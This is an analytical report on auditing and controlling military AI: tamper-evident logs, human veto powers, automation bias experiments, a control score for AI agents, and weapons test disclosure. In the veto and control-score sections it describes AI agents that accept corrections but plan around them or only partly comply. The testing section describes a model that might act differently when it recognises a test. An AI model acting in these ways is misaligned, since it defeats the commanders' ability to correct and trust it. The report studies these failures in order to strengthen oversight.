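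The chain also doesn't prove that the record is complete. The technology news site The Decoder reports that the US military missed a note saying that the Minab target was a school. If a note like that sits in a database that isn't connected to the log, every code will match even though the most important document is missing. People can also leave things out deliberately by switching off the logging, using a second system or settling the matter by phone.

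Auditors can narrow this gap but probably can't close it. Serial numbers reveal a missing entry in the middle of a log. A standard could also require the log to contain exactly one decision for every recommendation and one authorisation for every weapon fired. Auditors could then compare the log with things that are harder to hide, such as missile stocks. If two missiles have left a ship's launchers and the log contains only one authorisation, the log is missing an authorisation.

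### Gubrud and Altmann's glass boxes

The best-known plan to apply sealed records to weapons comes from the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics who want limits on military robots. Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, assumed a treaty that banned most autonomous weapons but allowed remotely operated ones. The same drone can be either, depending on its software, and even if a state allowed inspectors to read the code, it could install a different version after they left. Gubrud and Altmann therefore proposed to check afterwards whether a person had ordered each attack. It would work like this:

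1. The control console records the moments up to and including the choice of target and the command to fire. The record contains what the operator saw, a video of the operator's hands on the controls, the commands, and codes that identify the operator and the responsible commander. Both people might carry their codes on physical keys, without which the weapon would not work.
2. A "glass box" on the console stores a hash of this record with the time of the command. (The name plays on "black box": outsiders know exactly how the hardware and software work.) The hash and the time together form a "use of force identifier".
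3. The console sends the identifier to a second glass box on the weapon. That box also records when the weapon fired and stores a hash of the weapon's own data.
4. An international treaty organisation periodically collects the identifiers and inspects the boxes. The state keeps the records themselves.
5. If an attack looks suspicious, the organisation asks for the record and checks it against the hash. The time of the command must be earlier than the time of firing.

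Sauer (2013), in *ICRAC Working Paper Series launched*, called this "a first conceptual sketch", and Gubrud and Altmann have since filled in some of the detail. Gubrud (2014), in *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, suggested a quota of random checks, so that a state could not count on escaping checks by avoiding suspicion. Altmann (2024), in *Verification Is Possible*, wrote that the organisation might wait until a record no longer affected the fighting, which could take months but probably not much more than a year. Grounds for a check would include reactions too fast for a human, or a swarm that split into more groups than a plausible number of operators could control. Altmann also suggested a version without a treaty, in which a trusted intermediary holds the hashes and confirms on request that a recording is authentic.

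The extra cost should be small, because armed forces already routinely record their remote attacks. But eleven years after the original sketch, Altmann was still calling for basic development and testing, including a systematic study of cheating.

The sealing method is well established, but the sealed evidence is less reliable. Gubrud and Altmann concede that proving a command came from a particular person is difficult. A video of hands on a console is also less convincing now than in 2013, because AI can generate one. A state could let a machine give the command, then immediately seal a fabricated recording of a person giving it.

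The scheme also checks only whether a human properly ordered a strike, not whether the decision was sound. If people chose the Minab target and ordered the strike, as Semafor's sources suggest, the console would have recorded a proper human command and an inspector would have found no violation. To make the method useful for decision-support systems, states would also have to seal the earlier records, from a target's first nomination through every review and warning. That is a bigger task because these records may cover years and sit in several agencies' databases.

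### Lost drones, jammed links and secret sensors

Many attack drones explode on their targets, destroying their onboard memory. Altmann proposes that the drone send its data to the control station before it strikes, so that the station can compute and store both hashes. The record would then miss the last moments of the flight, when a drone with some autonomy might switch targets.

The other side may be able to fill some gaps in the record. Kallenborn (2025), in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*, notes that investigators can recover flight logs, images and video from downed drones. If a drone seems to have no means of receiving remote commands, that is strong evidence that it operated autonomously. However, military drones may encrypt their data or destroy themselves, and each side in the war in Ukraine has built and fielded more than a million drones, so investigators could examine only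 a small sample.

Under the 2013 design, the console sends its identifier to the weapon just after the engagement. If jamming starts at that moment, the identifier never arrives, and an investigator can't tell a remotely operated drone that lost its link from one that attacked autonomously.

Reversing the order would help. The console could send the hash of a sealed authorisation before the weapon fired, and the weapon could add that hash to its own record. A missing hash would then mean that the weapon had fired without authorisation. The hash would also show that the authorisation came first, because nobody can produce the hash of a record that doesn't exist yet, so investigators would depend less on matching two clocks, which jamming can disturb. However, a jammed weapon would have to hold its fire, and a military that wants autonomy because it expects jamming will object to that. Where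 states permit autonomous attacks, the weapon can at least store its entries until the link returns, note when it lost contact, and keep the last limits a person set.

Armed forces will also worry that the records reveal how well their sensors work. Gubrud and Altmann write that a thief who broke into the database would find "strings of gibberish", because outsiders would normally hold only hashes. This is a little too optimistic, since each identifier includes a time, and a list of times shows when and how often a force attacks. Depositing the identifiers later would make the list less useful to an enemy but give a forger more time to fake records.

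When the treaty organisation asks to see a record, Gubrud and Altmann want the state to be able to reveal selected details, but an inspector needs the entire file to recompute its hash. One remedy is to hash each field separately, with random characters added so that nobody can guess a short entry by trying the possibilities. The state could then reveal the command and the operator's identity while withholding the video. Waiting a year before disclosure protects sensor data less well than it protects information about troop movements, because a camera or radar may stay in service for decades. If the dispute is about what the camera could see, the state may have to show the images to a few cleared inspectors or leave the question unanswered.

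### Traceability is not explainability

Even an authentic and complete log may not show why a neural network gave a building its score. An outcome is explainable if somebody can give a true account of why the system produced it, and it can be fully traceable without being explainable.

*Trustworthy Orchestration Artificial Intelligence by the Ten Criteria with Control-Plane Governance* (Kang, Yang and Amin, 2025) separates explanation from record-keeping. One of its criteria requires a rationale for each action, with its evidence and uncertainty, and another requires a tamper-evident record of data and decisions. Official principles separate them less clearly. NATO combines "explainability and traceability" in one principle, while the US Department of Defense has a principle of traceability alone. *Code, Command, and Conflict* (Mishra, Pandey and colleagues, 2025) describes the US principle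 as a matter of training personnel in the necessary skills and methods. Two allies could therefore both promise traceability but mean quite different obligations. Negotiators have removed the term from the UN text on autonomous weapons.

Engineers can deliver traceability now, but they cannot yet reliably explain a model's outputs. Methods for working out what happens inside a neural network do not yet provide conclusive evidence that AI experts would universally accept, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*. A treaty that required an explanation for every targeting recommendation would either ban most modern systems or, more likely, lead to logs full of explanations that sound plausible but may be false.

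Investigators can still learn part of the reason by experiment. They load the preserved model, give it the original image and check that it returns the original score, say 0.91. Then they paint out the antennas on the roof. If the score drops to 0.30, the antennas mattered a lot. If it barely moves, they try the vehicles in the yard or the shape of the walls. This shows what the score depended on, but not how the network computed it. The experiment requires the full image and a working copy of the model, so a log that kept only fingerprints would not be enough.

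Many failures don't call for even that much. In a case like Minab, investigators could probably learn most of what they needed from the dates on the images and the list of dismissed warnings. Explanations would be more valuable where the data were current, the officer was careful and the model was still wrong. Mishra and colleagues want arms control agreements to require explainable systems of every state, because they think states may see adopting them alone as a strategic disadvantage.

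### Who gets to read the record

Commanders need quick access to a summary of the log. If it shows that a unit dismisses nine in ten warnings, or approves most targets in under twenty seconds, the commander can change the procedure the same week. Because the log may also incriminate commanders, they should be able to read it but not edit or delete it.

National investigators need far more, including the raw inputs and the working model. Secrecy is a smaller obstacle for them, since a government can give its own investigators clearance, but it becomes a greater one when elected representatives want to see their findings. In July, Stewart and Ali (2026) reported for Reuters that more than two dozen senators wanted the Minab findings within a week, and according to Erfan the Pentagon's review was still unreleased in late September. An audit trail would not have forced the Pentagon to publish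 anything, but if a congressional committee had held the hashes, its members could have checked whether the records they later received were the originals.

The Geneva Conventions require states to repress grave breaches (SIPRI, 2022), so some of these records may end up in court. A matching hash helps show that the judge has the same file that the system sealed. Witnesses would still have to establish that the sensor worked and that the person at the console was the one identified in the log. The accused must also be able to challenge the evidence, which is difficult when the important parts are classified or the model is opaque. *Autonomous Weapons Systems and Emerging Technologies* (2026) raises the same concern about evidence from complex systems and the right to a fair trial.

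A rival state would have the least access to the record, even though it would want to see it soonest. Under Altmann's scheme, the treaty organisation examines a record perhaps months after an attack. This may be soon enough to catch a treaty violation, but a crisis over a sunken ship could be over in days. The attacker could release the record early to show that no officer had ordered the strike, and a hash deposited within minutes of the attack would prove that the record had not been altered since. But governments will tend to release the records that clear them. If the attacker refuses to release the record, its rival can't tell whether it is hiding an order to strike or protecting secrets about its radar.

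## Human veto authority: when a person can really stop the system

An audit trail can show months later that an officer had no time to study a target, but a veto has to work before the missile lands. Governments could interpret "human veto authority" as at least four different powers.

### Approving, vetoing, aborting and switching off

An approval rule puts a human in the loop, so the system needs permission to act, while a veto rule in the narrow sense puts a human on the loop, so the system can act unless that person objects. Aborting stops an action that has already begun, such as a missile strike after launch. Switching off stops the entire system, including the parts that are working correctly. All four can stop an action, so each can serve as a human veto in the broad sense. But if nobody responds, an approval rule blocks the action, while the other three let it proceed.

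| Power | If nobody responds | Stage | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | No attack happens | Mission or engagement | An officer authorises a strike on a building |
| Veto a proposal | The attack goes ahead | Engagement | A supervisor has 20 seconds to reject an interception |
| Abort | The attack continues | Engagement | An operator steers a missile away from its target |
| Switch off | The system keeps running | Mission or engagement | A commander shuts down a group of drones after a software fault |

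If a government replaced the requirement for human approval with a 20-second window for objections, an attack that the old rule would have prevented would go ahead when jamming cut the link to the operator. The government could still tell its neighbours that a human had the final say.

At the design stage, engineers decide which of these powers can exist. They choose whether a missile has a receiver for an abort command, and what a drone does when it loses contact. At the mission stage, a commander sets the area, the hours and the types of target, or refuses to use the system. At the engagement stage, an operator deals with one target and can use only the powers that the engineers and the commander have left in place.

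Decision-support systems need a slightly different rule. The veto has to apply to the strike order as well as the recommendation, because switching off the software that proposed a target does not recall an order that a planner has already sent to a ship.

Switching off can also be dangerous. An air defence battery that shuts down exposes the people it protects, and a drone that loses power falls on whatever is below it. Designers therefore need to choose a safe state in advance. *The Controllability Trap* (Sahoo, 2026) suggests returning to base, holding position or powering down.

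### How a veto differs from control and judgement

Governments more often promise "meaningful human control" or "appropriate levels of human judgment" than a veto. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development website, compares the official wordings. US Directive 3000.09 requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise appropriate judgment. British defence documents use both "appropriate human oversight" and "meaningful human control", while NATO prefers "appropriate levels of judgment and care".

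Suppose a commander sends a drone to hunt for radars over an uninhabited island for two hours. The commander knows how the drone performs and accepts that nobody can contact it after launch, so nobody has a veto once it has left. This could well still count as appropriate judgement, and some people would call it meaningful control because the limits on area and time are so tight.

An operator with a stop button has a formal veto, but hardly any control if targets scroll past too quickly to read. In remarks published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA, 2026), Ingvild Bode, a professor of international politics at the University of Southern Denmark, uses the word "nominal" for control that people only appear to exercise.

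A veto is a narrower requirement than control or judgement, so it is easier to test. An investigator can ask whether a particular person could have stopped a particular action.

### Six conditions for a real veto

Bode also leads the AutoPractices Project, which studies what people can do in practice when they work with military AI. Its *Strengthening Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2026) defines human agency as the capacity to understand and foresee what a system will do, to decide on a suitable action in time, and to act in a way that affects how the system is used. To use a veto, a person therefore needs time, independent information, competence, formal authority, a working technical means to stop the system, and freedom from punishment for doing so. A veto can fail if any of these is missing.

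A system might propose to strike a warehouse because it has classified the building as an ammunition store. If displaced families moved in last week, the officer who reviews the proposal should stop the strike.

A person can only use a veto well if they have time to check the target. Suppose an officer has 20 seconds to decide whether to stop a strike on a warehouse, but the drone video shows a child walking out of the door only after two minutes. *Loyal Wingmen, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Enhancement* describes a similar danger for fighter pilots who supervise armed drones. In the rush of combat, they could overlook a civilian aircraft that AI had wrongly put on a list of targets.

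**Independent information.** To catch a model's error, an officer needs information that the model did not use. Suppose a model labels a site an "ammunition store" based on a satellite image taken before families arrived there. If the officer has an hour to review the strike but sees only that same image, the extra time will only make the officer more confident in the wrong answer. The Decoder, citing the Guardian, reports that Maven uses automated reasoning to evaluate the legal grounds for a strike. If such an evaluation starts from the label "ammunition store", it will repeat the original error but look like an independent check.

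Real veto authority requires competence. An officer may have fresh radar images but be unable to interpret them, or may not know that the model learned to recognise warehouses in a region where nobody lives in them. The AutoPractices Project recommends recording such gaps in the training data and making sure that people read the record.

A person needs formal authority to stop a strike. Without it, an analyst who sees families at the target might type a warning into a comment field that the planner never opens. Something similar may have happened to the analyst who reportedly questioned the Minab target.

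A veto can fail for technical reasons. For example, an officer may press "cancel" when the order has already reached an aircraft through another channel. The failure can be harder to see with AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks in several steps. Sahoo describes an agent that formally accepts a correction and then plans around it, so its behaviour hardly changes.

**The officer must not be penalized for using the veto.** An officer may be able to stop a strike but know that the last two people who did so lost their posts for slowing the campaign. Even without such threats, an officer can have more reason to approve a strike than to cancel it. If rockets from a cancelled target later kill soldiers, the officer who cancelled the strike gets the blame, whereas an officer who approves a bad target shares the blame with analysts and software.

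An inspector could check the officer's written authority, ask to see the cancel button work and find the review time in the logs. Fear of punishment would be much harder to detect, although a sudden drop in refusals after an officer is dismissed would be a clue.

### How much time a thousand targets leave

The opening of the Iran war illustrates the workload. US forces struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with help from Maven, according to a Washington Post report cited in The News' *Anthropic’s AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran* (2026). Experts cited by RTÉ, the Irish broadcaster, said this was roughly twice the scale of the "shock and awe" assault on Iraq in 2003.

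A day has 86,400 seconds, so one reviewer working without a pause would have 86 seconds for each of 1,000 targets. Longer reviews need more people:

| Time per target | Reviewers at work at all times | People needed on eight-hour shifts |
|---|---|---|
| 86 seconds | 1 | 3 |
| 10 minutes | 7 | 21 |
| 1 hour | 42 | 126 |

If two people have to review every target separately, all of these numbers double.

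These reports do not give the number of people who reviewed the Iranian targets or the time they spent. Analysts may have studied many of the targets months or years before the war. The Decoder writes that the system suggested "hundreds" of targets, so AI may not have nominated all 1,000. A planner would also need spare reviewers, because targets arrive in bursts and some take far longer to review than others.

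Still, the table shows that a large military has enough people for a serious review, which needs dozens of trained staff when an air campaign employs thousands. The danger is that commanders use the software to cut those staff. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* quotes an assessment of US Army exercises in which a targeting cell of about 20 people matched one from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000. If they did nothing else, 20 people spread over three shifts could give each of 1,000 daily targets about ten minutes.

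Software can also free up time for judgement. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who founded the Maven programme, said that people used to spend 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. If Maven does the gathering, reviewers could examine each target much more closely even as the whole process speeds up, but only if commanders don't use the saved time to strike more targets. A researcher from CSET, a centre at Georgetown University, has argued that "machine speed" can be a misnomer and that people must demand time for human judgement. Critics at a Washington hearing in September were more worried. They warned that AI targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

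According to early accounts, operators of Lavender, an Israeli system for identifying suspected militants, had only seconds to decide on a strike. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, judge that this was probably incorrect and that Israel's use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels its commanders were willing to accept. If they are right, commanders made the most important decision when they set the confidence threshold, before operators reviewed any individual target.

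Review time is useful only if reviewers catch mistakes. Suppose a system makes 1,000 target nominations in a day and 2%, or 20, are wrong. A reviewer who catches 60% of the errors lets 8 through, while one who catches 10% lets 18 through. Both could truthfully report that a human had reviewed every target.

A second reviewer who also catches 60% of errors would reduce the 8 missed errors to about 3, if the two reviewers make mistakes independently. If both look at the same outdated image, the second might catch none of the 8.

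Even the good reviewer will refuse some correct nominations. If this reviewer rejects 5% of the 980 correct nominations, that adds 49 mistaken refusals to the 12 that caught real errors, and only about one in five of the 61 refusals is justified. A commander who looked at those refusals might conclude that the reviewer was a nuisance, although the reviewer had prevented 12 wrongful strikes. In this way, using the veto can start to carry a penalty that no one intended.

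### How well people catch a machine's mistakes

In 2003, the American Patriot air defence system was involved in two friendly-fire accidents that killed three people. Failures in its automated tracking and in the equipment that distinguishes friendly aircraft from enemy aircraft and missiles contributed to both. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes a cascade of human and machine failures that began with an error in an automated decision aid. The crews' established practice of defaulting to the automated settings made the failures worse. These accidents suggest that automation bias can be built into an organisation's routine, so telling individual operators to be more sceptical may not be enough.

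The crew of the USS Vincennes made the opposite error. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system correctly identified an Iranian aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. Psychologists use the term "algorithm aversion" for such distrust of a reliable machine. A veto also lets people make this mistake, though wrongly vetoing a strike usually does less irreversible damage than wrongly approving one.

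Horowitz and Kahn tested both tendencies in 2022, before chatbots were in wide use, with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then received advice, randomly right or wrong, from a supposed AI or human analyst, and could change their answer. With AI advice, the estimated chance of changing an answer was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% at its peak for those with some, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI.

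Changing an answer isn't necessarily a mistake, however. The participants had averaged only 2.65 out of 5 in practice, barely better than a coin toss, so they had little to lose by taking advice.

In 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were of similar age and had attended university. In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time and the others 9.0%. Only some of those rounds contained wrong advice, so these percentages understate how often wrong advice misled people. In the rounds with wrong advice, the estimated rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the others, after adjusting for differences such as age and practice scores.

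The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when told that the adviser had been extensively tested as when told that testing was still under way. The civilians changed theirs at nearly the same rate in both cases. Training may explain why the groups differed, but the study cannot prove it, because cadets differ from civilians in many other ways and the two surveys were three years apart.

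Both groups reportedly rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds, but that probably overstates their distrust. Judging by the number of rounds analysed, the researchers seem to have included every easier round with AI advice, even those in which the participant had already answered correctly and had no reason to switch.

Other experiments are less encouraging. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* reports two studies in which a robot commented on people's decisions in simulated strikes. Its feedback was random, yet it reduced their accuracy by about 20%. People were less willing to change their minds after identifying someone as a civilian ally than after identifying someone as an enemy. This is mildly reassuring because it suggests that people resist bad advice to kill more than bad advice to hold fire.

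Medical research offers a better test of expertise. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figure fell from 82% to 46%. The catch rates of 60% and 10% in the hypothetical above are therefore not unrealistic, although reading a mammogram is different from reviewing a target.

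The radiologists also saw far more errors than a targeting officer would if only 2% of nominations were wrong. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people make more errors of this kind when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. A more accurate system may therefore make fewer mistakes but leave its reviewers less able to catch the ones that remain.

None of these experiments tested serving officers on real targeting work. In the aircraft and robot studies, participants also gave their own answer before the machine gave its answer. In Maven, according to CSIS, a yellow box already surrounds a potential target when the user sees the image, which could well make independent judgement harder. Militaries could have reviewers record their own assessment before they see the machine's, as in those studies, at least for a sample of targets.

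Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, argues that having a human in the loop does not by itself remove the dangers of AI weapons, and cites a false US intelligence report about a Chinese ship. The evidence supports this argument, but it also shows that people vary widely in how often they follow bad advice, so the conditions they work under are worth regulating.

### What the AutoPractices Project recommends

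The AutoPractices Project collected practical advice from 49 specialists in different fields and regions and organised it by the stages of a system's life, from the decision to develop it through to its retirement. The project insists on starting early, because design decisions may leave senior commanders with less agency than they think they have.

Before development, officials should decide what the system is for, where it must not operate and how much risk they will accept. Higher risk should mean more human intervention. Designers should then build displays that offer several courses of action and show which data led the system to select a target and when it is malfunctioning. The displays should not nudge users towards one option or overload them with information.

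Testing should include the people who will use the system. A model can perform well in a laboratory and still be useless if its operator cannot tell when it has failed. The project proposes that operators practise with ambiguous cases and system failures, and keep checking the machine's output against other sources so that they don't lose the skill.

It suggests having ways to slow, override or deactivate a system during operations, and having more than one operator review targeting decisions. Commanders can also adopt "tactical patience", which means deliberately using the system at a slower pace. Reviews after use should pass what operators have learned back to developers and testers.

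These recommendations cover most of the six conditions. They are weakest on punishment, where the project calls for organisational cultures that encourage honest exchange but does not propose protection for an officer who refuses a strike. They also set no minimum review times or maximum workloads. Leaving those limits to each organisation is sensible because systems vary so much, but a state could adopt every recommendation and still give its reviewers 86 seconds per target. The advice reflects the specialists' experience, and nobody has yet tested how much difference the complete set makes.

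### A score for control over AI agents

Sahoo attempts to put numbers on control. His proposed control quality score is meant for agents that interpret orders, make plans and use software tools over long periods. With such agents, he argues, it is less useful to ask whether a human is in the loop than how good the human's control is at a given moment. The score combines six components, each between 0 and 1:

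| Component | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Interpretation | How closely the agent's understanding of orders matches what the operators meant |
| Correction | How much the agent's behaviour changes after a correction, compared with the change the operator wanted |
| Belief | The gap between the agent's confidence and the operator's on the assessment where they disagree most |
| Irreversibility | How much remains of a budget, set by the commander, for actions that nobody can undo |
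| Synchronisation | How recently the operator and the agent confirmed a shared picture of the situation |
| Swarm coherence | The share of agents in a group that respond properly and follow their orders |

The overall score is the lowest of the six component scores, so high scores on five components cannot offset a low score on the sixth. Above 0.8, the mission continues normally. Between 0.6 and 0.8, the commander checks the agents more often. Below 0.6, the agents may take only reversible actions, and below 0.4 they hold position and need explicit authorisation for each action. Below 0.2, they switch off into their safe state. Software outside the agents enforces these restrictions, so an agent's own reasoning cannot override them.

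To detect trouble early, the system would also send small, harmless corrections that the agent cannot distinguish from ordinary orders. An agent that ignored a request to turn a minor sensor might later ignore an order to abort.

Sahoo illustrates the score with an invented mission in which eight drones watch a river crossing. After 23 minutes, an enemy feeds them false sensor data, which leads three drones to identify an important target nearby, and the score drops from 0.92 to 0.64. Five minutes later, the commander tells them to disregard the target. One drone acknowledges the order but makes only 40% of the intended change. The score falls to 0.58, which restricts all the drones to reversible actions. The commander then resets that drone's assessment using verified sources, and by minute 45 the score is back at 0.86.

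The scores in the example also depend heavily on the calibration, which Sahoo acknowledges still needs empirical work. At the start of the mission, a correction ratio of 0.92 produces a component of 0.92. At minute 28, a ratio of 0.4 produces 0.67, because Sahoo now divides it by a target of 0.6. Without that division, the component and the overall score would both be 0.4, on the border of the level at which all offensive action stops.

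An agent that had used just over 40% of its irreversibility budget exactly as planned would push the score below 0.6 and lose permission to do anything irreversible, even though nobody had lost control of it. Commanders could avoid this by setting very large budgets, but then they would do little to limit the agent.

Sahoo also warns that the checkpoints, test corrections and dashboards could overload the operators they are supposed to help. He also warns that an enemy could deliberately lower the score, for instance by feeding in strange data, to stop the drones without attacking them. He suggests varying the thresholds at random and keeping them secret, which would make this harder but also make the drones' behaviour less predictable to their own commanders.

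The score mostly measures whether the machine responds to the person. Its largest omission is whether that person has enough time, independent information and freedom to refuse. Automation bias could even improve the score, because an operator who adopted the agent's confidence in every assessment would reduce the belief gap to zero and the dashboard would show excellent control.

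## Test transparency: what results prove and what can be disclosed

Sahoo's thresholds for restraining drones still need testing, and so does any assurance that an officer can stop a machine in time. Test transparency should reassure other states only as far as the tests can prove such claims, and AI tests often prove less than a good score suggests.

### Testing, evaluation, verification and validation

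Testing means running a system under known conditions and recording what it does. To test software that searches drone video for mobile rocket launchers and marks them for an officer, testers might play it 3,000 video clips and note which vehicles it marks. Evaluation means judging whether the results are good enough for a particular use. If the software misses 4% of launchers and mistakes one truck in 500 for a launcher, someone has to decide whether a commander can accept those error rates.

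*Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons* (Regan and Davidovic, 2023) distinguishes two further steps, verification and validation. Verification, which has a different meaning in arms control, checks whether the system meets its specification. If the specification calls for a warning whenever a marked vehicle is within 200 metres of a hospital, engineers can place vehicles at 190 and 210 metres and confirm that only the nearer one sets off the warning. Validation checks whether the specification serves the users' purpose. Software that passes verification could still fail validation if crews on an exercise found that the warning appeared in a corner of the screen that nobody watches.

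The Pentagon's Joint AI Center proposed testing an algorithm alone, then with its operators, then inside the larger system, and finally with real users in realistic scenarios. A government that announces a successful test could mean any of these stages. A badly placed warning would pass the first stage, because it tests the algorithm without its operators.

### What a clean test record proves

Suppose the launcher software makes no false identification in *n* trials. If its true failure rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

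(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so:

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three. The last column of the table applies it to a force whose software classifies 10,000 vehicles a day.

| Trials without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day at that rate |
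|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 100 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 10 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 |

The software may be much better than the bound, or even perfect. But testers can't use 300 clean trials to distinguish a perfect system from one that fails once in 200, because the second would also complete 300 trials without a failure about 22% of the time. To show a failure rate below 1 in 1,000, testers need about 3,000 trials if they see no failures, or about 4,700 if they see one.

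Browne and Bailey (2025), in *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, expect AI systems to need thousands of simulated sorties or test cases where a physical system might need only a few test conditions. Few militaries can run thousands of live trials of aircraft or weapons. The Pentagon's independent test office, the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), also relies on simulation because live tests can't cover every combat scenario. It insists on comparing the simulations with physical tests, and according to its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), it rejected one test plan and one broader test strategy because the programmes lacked the resources to do this. Even 30,000 simulated trials provide no evidence of how a system performs in smoke if the simulator doesn't include smoke.

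### Why the figure may not hold in war

Suppose the launcher software makes one error per 10,000 vehicles in clear air and one per 50 in smoke, and 1% of the test clips contain smoke. Its error rate in testing is then about 3 in 10,000, and it has a 41% chance of completing 3,000 trials without an error. In a war where smoke covers 30% of scenes, the rate rises to about 60 in 10,000, or 20 times the test rate. The testers' claim that the rate was below 1 in 1,000 was correct only for their own mix of clips.

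Weapons testing often falls short. Across 26 evaluations of all kinds of weapons in fiscal year 2025, DOT&E judged the testing adequate in 16, partly adequate in six and inadequate in four. The causes included test ranges that could not reproduce realistic combat and differences between the systems tested and those that troops received. The gap between testing and real use is harder to judge with AI because, as Browne and Bailey point out, mechanical systems usually fail in predictable and repeatable ways, while AI failures depend on context.

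An enemy can also choose the conditions. If one paint pattern in a million makes the software overlook a launcher, random trials will almost certainly miss it, but an enemy who finds that pattern will paint it on every launcher. A larger sample barely helps, because the enemy doesn't choose patterns at random. Browne and Bailey therefore recommend red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to break the system. If a good red team finds nothing in a month, any weakness is probably hard to find, which is useful to know but doesn't give testers a failure rate.

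The rule of three also assumes that trials are independent. Suppose the 3,000 clips come from 30 flights, each supplying 100 clips of the same area in the same light. The software may get many of those 100 right or wrong for the same reason. A rough formula for the effective number of trials is *n*/(1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*), where *m* is the number of clips per flight and *ρ*, from 0 to 1, measures how strongly outcomes within a flight are correlated. If *ρ* is only 0.1, the 3,000 clips are equivalent to about 275 independent trials, and the bound rises from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 90. If *ρ* is 1, they are equivalent to 30 trials, and the bound is about 1 in 10. Errors also cluster for this reason when the software is in use, so a hundred drones running the same model could all misidentify the same ship.

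A clean test record applies only to the version of the system that was tested, so strictly speaking the count returns to zero after retraining. Engineers can rerun the old clips, but once they have used those clips to correct the model, a good score on them proves little about how it will handle new ones. Even simpler equipment changes after its main test. A new American detector for chemical weapons completed its main operational test in August 2024, and the programme then updated its software to reduce false alarms. DOT&E stopped overseeing the detector in July 2025, on the grounds that development had stabilised, although the programme had not finished retesting the upgrades.

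Some systems behave differently when they recognise a test. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to detect laboratory emissions tests and to run their pollution controls fully only during those tests. A language model might do something similar without anyone programming it to, because exercises often contain invented place names and unusually tidy messages. It could recommend restraint in an exercise but a missile strike in a real crisis. Testers can make exercises more realistic, or run the model in "shadow mode", where it works on live data but nobody acts on its recommendations. However, running it in shadow mode during peacetime does not show how it would behave in a crisis.

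Militaries can respond by limiting what they field. Regan and Davidovic discuss releasing only the functions that testers have already certified, increasing autonomy in steps, and designing systems to fail "gracefully", meaning without causing harm or endangering the wider operation. For example, the launcher software could stop marking anything once it detected smoke, and a neighbouring state might find that rule more reassuring than an accuracy figure.

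### A ladder of disclosure

A government can disclose as little as the fact that it tests, or go as far as letting foreign officers watch a live system operate. The table shows seven levels of disclosure, using the launcher software as the example.

| What the owner discloses | What a rival learns about safety | What a rival learns about weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A testing process exists | Somebody has the job of finding faults | Almost nothing |
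| 2. The methods | Whether the tests include smoke, jamming and tired crews | Which conditions the tests leave out |
| 3. The pass criteria | How many false identifications the owner accepts | How cautious the software is, and perhaps how to make it hold back |
| 4. Aggregate results | Whether systems ever fail the tests | Broad problem areas, such as poor cyber defences |
| 5. Results by scenario | When an accident is most likely | Smoke hides launchers |
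| 6. Observers attend tests | Whether the system behaves as described, at least that day | Its speed, range and reactions |
| 7. Joint tests | How the two sides' systems react to each other | Signals and tactics to record and train on |

The first level of disclosure is easy for governments to provide but offers little reassurance, because a government can have a test office and ignore its findings. Even at this level, governments limit what they release. In July 2026, DOT&E's *Publications* page gave the public a list from May of the programmes it oversaw, but the version it updated weekly required a Defense Department access card.

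Pass criteria mean little without the test methods. "Fewer than one error in 1,000" could be measured on 3,000 separate flights or on 3,000 clips from a single afternoon.

DOT&E's annual report gives aggregate results, although it also discusses individual programmes. Of the 11 systems whose effectiveness the office could assess in fiscal 2025, it found four effective, four partly effective and three ineffective. A foreign reader can conclude that the testers find faults and report them. But the report also lists what the testers lack, including a mobile target that accurately represents a diesel-electric submarine. A navy with such submarines might infer that American torpedoes have never had a fully realistic trial against them.

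Safety and security conflict sharply when states disclose test results for each scenario. If a state reveals that its software misidentifies vehicles in smoke, its neighbours learn when to expect accidents, but an enemy also learns that it could cause errors by lighting fires.

Regan and Davidovic suggest letting outsiders watch a system operate without showing them its algorithms. These observers don't necessarily learn more than someone who reads the test results, because the host picks the day and the conditions. If they see ten successful runs, the failure rate could still be as high as 26%, by the exact version of the calculation above. They would learn more if they could choose some of the conditions.

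Joint tests could reveal faults that neither side would find alone, such as a drone that mistakes a ship's defensive radar for preparation to attack. The United States and other countries already use each other's ranges under the US International Test and Evaluation Program. Rivals are unlikely to bring their real software to a shared range, but they could agree on a set of encounters and each run them at home.

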